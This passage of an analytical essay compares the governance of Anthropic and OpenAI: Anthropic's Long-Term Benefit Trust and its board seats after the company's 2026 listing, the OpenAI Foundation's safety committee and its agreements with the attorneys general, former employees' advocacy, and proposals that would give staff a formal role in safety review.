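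The electorate would also be narrow, and management could shape it through hiring. Contractors who test models or label data might have no vote. Letting long-term contractors vote would bring in people with lower pay and less stock, but the voters would still be a tiny and unusual part of the population.

The public would not have chosen the employee directors, and a critic might ask why a few thousand engineers should decide how the public may use AI or what an army may buy. Defenders can reply that the public did not choose the founders either. A company is normally free to decline a military contract, so employees who voted against one would share in a choice executives already make. They would not overrule an elected government, which could still buy from another company or change the law.

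That reply justifies moving some power from founders to employees, but not giving employees the final word. Their claim is strongest when they want to make the board examine a danger or delay a release until someone independent has checked it, and weaker when they want to settle a question that divides the public, such as whether to sell AI to the military. A board could reserve other seats for directors chosen by people outside the company, so that neither investors nor staff had a majority. Employees would then need to persuade someone who did not depend on the company for a salary or own its shares.

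## The oversight bodies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI already let people outside management choose directors. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a charitable foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's main business. Employees don't elect any members of the trust or the foundation. But former OpenAI employees campaigned in 2025 to keep the business under the charity's control, and two state attorneys general imposed legal conditions that included part of what they wanted.

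### Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs had just joined (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

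Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said this might help preserve the company's mission or might make the trustees less independent (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It could elect fewer at first, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number was to rise in stages.

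Shortly before Anthropic went public, directors elected by the trust did not hold a majority of the board, because one of the trust's four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists the three directors the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could have broken a three-to-three tie.

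### What the November listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the listing, holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, and investors with preferred shares elected Razavi. Now all voting shareholders elect those three directors together, and the founders' single share, called Class F, carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders can fill all three seats if they agree. If most of them cannot agree, their votes are generally split in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes, according to Popular AI.

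New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and the founders gave up none of their control to raise it.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms after most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. A hostile buyer could therefore not replace the whole board at once. The trust would keep its majority, and nobody else would have a guaranteed majority of the remaining votes.

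Employees can vote their special shares, called Class E, on only a limited set of matters, but one of these could be important. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) ("Anthropic's listing is near"), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote.

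Suppose the trust wants to remove the designated director because she keeps voting with the three directors the founders elected. The committee objects, and employees vote to keep her, so she and those three keep their majority of four votes out of seven. If employees had backed the trust, it could have replaced her and perhaps won the majority back. On a board divided this way, employees would decide which side controls the company.

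But the nominating committee starts the vote, not employees, and one of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Amodei therefore helps decide when employees vote. She would presumably refer a dispute to them when she expected them to side with the company's leaders, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. The vote can check the trust, but it gives employees no way to act against the founders.

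### Who can change or enforce the trust

The charter that loops analysed in October did not let other shareholders override the trust. They could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. According to loops, any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

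*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave this secrecy more weight. It argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has described the shareholders' power as a failsafe for an experimental design, usable only by a very large majority. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the trust is without knowing how large the majority must be and whose shares count.

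Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. An employee with a large holding might join such a group, but only as an investor. No state official supervises the trust the way attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation.

The October filing also provides for the Class T share passing to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The charter would still require directors to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but the new holder could choose most of the directors, who decide how much weight that purpose gets.

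### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and a separate class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the first restructuring plan, points out that this power is not exclusive. Others may be able to dismiss a director, though only the foundation could appoint the replacement.

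The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over products than Anthropic's trustees do. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own safety thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

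A group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. The committee can stop a release only by stepping in, so it needs to hear about a problem in time. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Frazier had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that expressly required management to leave such a decision to the board.

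Unusually, OpenAI's directors must also consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balance it against shareholders' financial interests. The rule gives a cautious director a good answer to an angry investor, but it would be hard to use against an incautious director, who could argue that a quick release served the mission.

### What the two states can enforce

OpenAI made these promises to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met their conditions.

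California's memorandum is the firmer of the two arrangements. OpenAI and the attorney general both signed it, a San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI's management therefore cannot withdraw from it alone, as Google did from its weapons pledge. Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions for a statement of no objection and represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, who are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over disputes, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

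The memorandum still allows the structure to change. The foundation's board may give up its special shares, and with them its control of the company. The foundation must give California complete written notice at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can use that time to demand documents and hire experts at the foundation's expense, but cannot veto the change and would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The foundation can also reduce the safety committee's authority after giving notice.

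OpenAI does not have to notify California before making ordinary business decisions, such as signing its Pentagon contract in February 2026. Senior OpenAI staff must meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, so officials could ask about such a contract, but the memorandum does not give them the power to cancel it.

Enforcement of the memorandum depends heavily on the officials' interest, because it binds and benefits only its two parties and nobody else can take OpenAI to court over it. For example, Delaware wanted the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was already one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second in September 2026, when he joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's. California's version, however,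 required the second director to be someone who was already on the foundation's board in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Unless another director has since left the company's board, California has to either accept Christiano or insist on its condition.

### The former employees' campaign

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the charity's control. In December 2024 the company proposed that the charity become a large shareholder in an independent business and spend its wealth on causes such as health and education.

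On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the charity's control of OpenAI was essential to its mission and that executives had cited this control to recruit and keep staff. One of the twelve, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Former colleagues who had signed one could not safely have joined such a brief before OpenAI released them in 2024.

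Less than two weeks later, Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the two attorneys general. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, including Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, along with three Nobel laureates and other experts. One of the laureates was Oliver Hart, the economist who helped develop the idea of amoral drift. The signatories asked the officials to question OpenAI about the plan, stop it, and keep the charity in control. They also listed safeguards that the plan would remove or weaken, including several concerning AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work).

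| Safeguard the signatories wanted to keep | What the October 2025 terms contain |
|---|---|
| The charity controls the business | The foundation appoints all the company's directors |
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | Only on safety and security issues |
| Most directors are independent | Most of the company's directors must be independent |
| Investors' returns have a cap | No cap, but the foundation owns 26% of the shares |
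| AGI belongs to the charity | The foundation may use the company's models and research |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it instead | OpenAI must publish the charter that contains this promise |

OpenAI dropped the first plan on 5 May, 12 days after the letter became public. It said the charity would stay in control, and credited the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general about another petition, OpenAI (2025) still rejected its critics' legal case, saying a full account of the facts would show it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law.

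The former employees were probably less decisive than the timing makes them look. Delaware had opened its review on 9 October 2024, six months before they filed anything, and its attorney general attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware and California. Officials may overstate their own role, but both attorneys general had the power to sue. Dozens of California charities had also asked their attorney general to intervene. Musk was fighting the conversion in court, and in February 2025 he had offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to buy out the charity cheaply. Investors led by SoftBank had also agreed to provide OpenAI with up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

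The former employees provided first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had told its staff about the charity, which the other critics could not. This evidence could help a state argue that the company had treated the charity's control as a binding promise. The former employees probably strengthened a case that officials were already making. They probably could not have won it without those officials, because they had no standing to enforce the charity's purpose and could no longer threaten to resign.

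The gain is better protected than Google's weapons pledge was, but it is only 13 months old, and the pledge lasted more than six years. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor who has little interest in AI or is friendlier to OpenAI could agree to end the memorandum or never go to court to enforce it. The former employees also had no control over what the officials accepted, and the cap on investors' returns disappeared. Not For Private Gain said that how OpenAI ran the new structure might matter more than its legal terms, and named five signs to watch for over the following year.

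### What current employees can ask of these bodies

Employees do not choose Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who pick their own successors. Employees can write to either group, but neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's published conditions require anyone to hear an employee or reply. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote to its oversight bodies without any right to an answer.

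Employees can reach OpenAI's safety committee indirectly. The memorandum entitles the committee's chair, Kolter, to everything the company's board regularly receives and to any other safety information the board receives. The anonymous reports that SB 53 requires companies to share with their directors should therefore reach him, and he can ask his committee to act. At Anthropic, such reports go to the directors whom the trust elected, but SB 53 does not require anyone to pass them on to the trustees.

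An employee who contacts a trustee directly may also have less legal protection, because a trustee with no say in management may not count under SB 53 as a person with authority over the employee. A member of OpenAI's safety committee fits that description better because members can help halt a release, though no court has decided the question.

OpenAI's employees, unlike Anthropic's, can tell California's attorney general that the company is breaking the memorandum. The attorney general can then sue, though the employees themselves cannot. If the breach also appeared to violate charity law, California's general whistleblower law would protect employees who reported it. An employee who saw executives overrule the safety committee could give the state evidence that it would otherwise have trouble finding.

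### Criticisms and the companies' replies

Critics of both structures doubt that the overseers will stand up to the people they oversee. Frazier called Anthropic's trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, thought OpenAI's final terms were much better than earlier proposals but worried that directors who sit on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by keeping Kolter and Christiano off the company's board. It must also train directors who serve on both boards in their separate duties every year, but its own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training.

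Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did try to use its authority when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but it failed because staff and investors would not accept the decision. The new terms do nothing to prevent that from happening again.

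Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of its four members in October was best known for work on AI safety. Christiano, who is best known for such work, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now serves at OpenAI's foundation. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic stressed his experience of economic shocks and called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees can provide that check only through the directors they choose, and they will have trouble choosing directors who can assess safety arguments if they lack that ability themselves.

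Others object that the founders have too much control. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and defends the provisions for a future without the trust's special share as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility". The company declined to comment to Reuters on the arrangements. Outsiders also have difficulty assessing how either body behaves because, as Aprill pointed out, companies do not have to publish much about their governance. OpenAI must, however, report publicly every year on progress towards its mission.

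### How staff could gain a formal role

Anthropic's employees could elect one of the five trustees. The current trustees could let them fill the existing vacancy now, but employees would keep the right to elect a trustee only if the trust agreement guaranteed it. They would have to elect an outsider, because trustees may not have a financial interest in the company and most employees own shares. The other four trustees could outvote the elected one, but that trustee would still help choose directors and could tell the others about employees' concerns.

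Employees would have more influence if 10% of them could call the Class E vote on the designated director. They would no longer depend on a committee that includes the company's president, and could then support the trust against the founders as well as the founders against the trust. The founders would probably have to agree to such a change, and they have little reason to.

At OpenAI, staff could have a right to make the safety committee examine a decision. The rule might read:

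> If at least 5% of employees sign a request, the Safety and Security Committee must review the release or training run it names within 30 days. The Committee must interview up to five employees chosen by the signatories and give all the signatories written reasons for its decision. The Company must not proceed until the Committee decides. An independent lawyer must verify the signatures and keep the names from the Company. The Company must not punish anyone for signing.

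At a company with about 4,500 employees, the threshold would be 225 signatures. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have met it, but the 93 who signed the letter on military use would have fallen short, and the rule would not have covered a Pentagon contract in any case. A lower threshold would let smaller groups raise a danger that few people had seen, but those groups could also delay every release with repeated requests. Limiting requests to one per model would reduce that risk.

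The committee could hear the employees and still approve the release, in which case the employees would get an answer and a delay of up to a month. Or they might persuade the committee to use its own power to halt the release.

Where OpenAI wrote the rule down would affect how long it lasted. Management could cancel an internal policy. If the foundation's board made the rule part of the committee's authority, it would have to warn California before making a material change. If OpenAI and the attorney general added it to their memorandum, neither could remove it alone, and the state could enforce it in court. Employees would still need a separate contractual right to sue if the committee ignored their request and the state did nothing.
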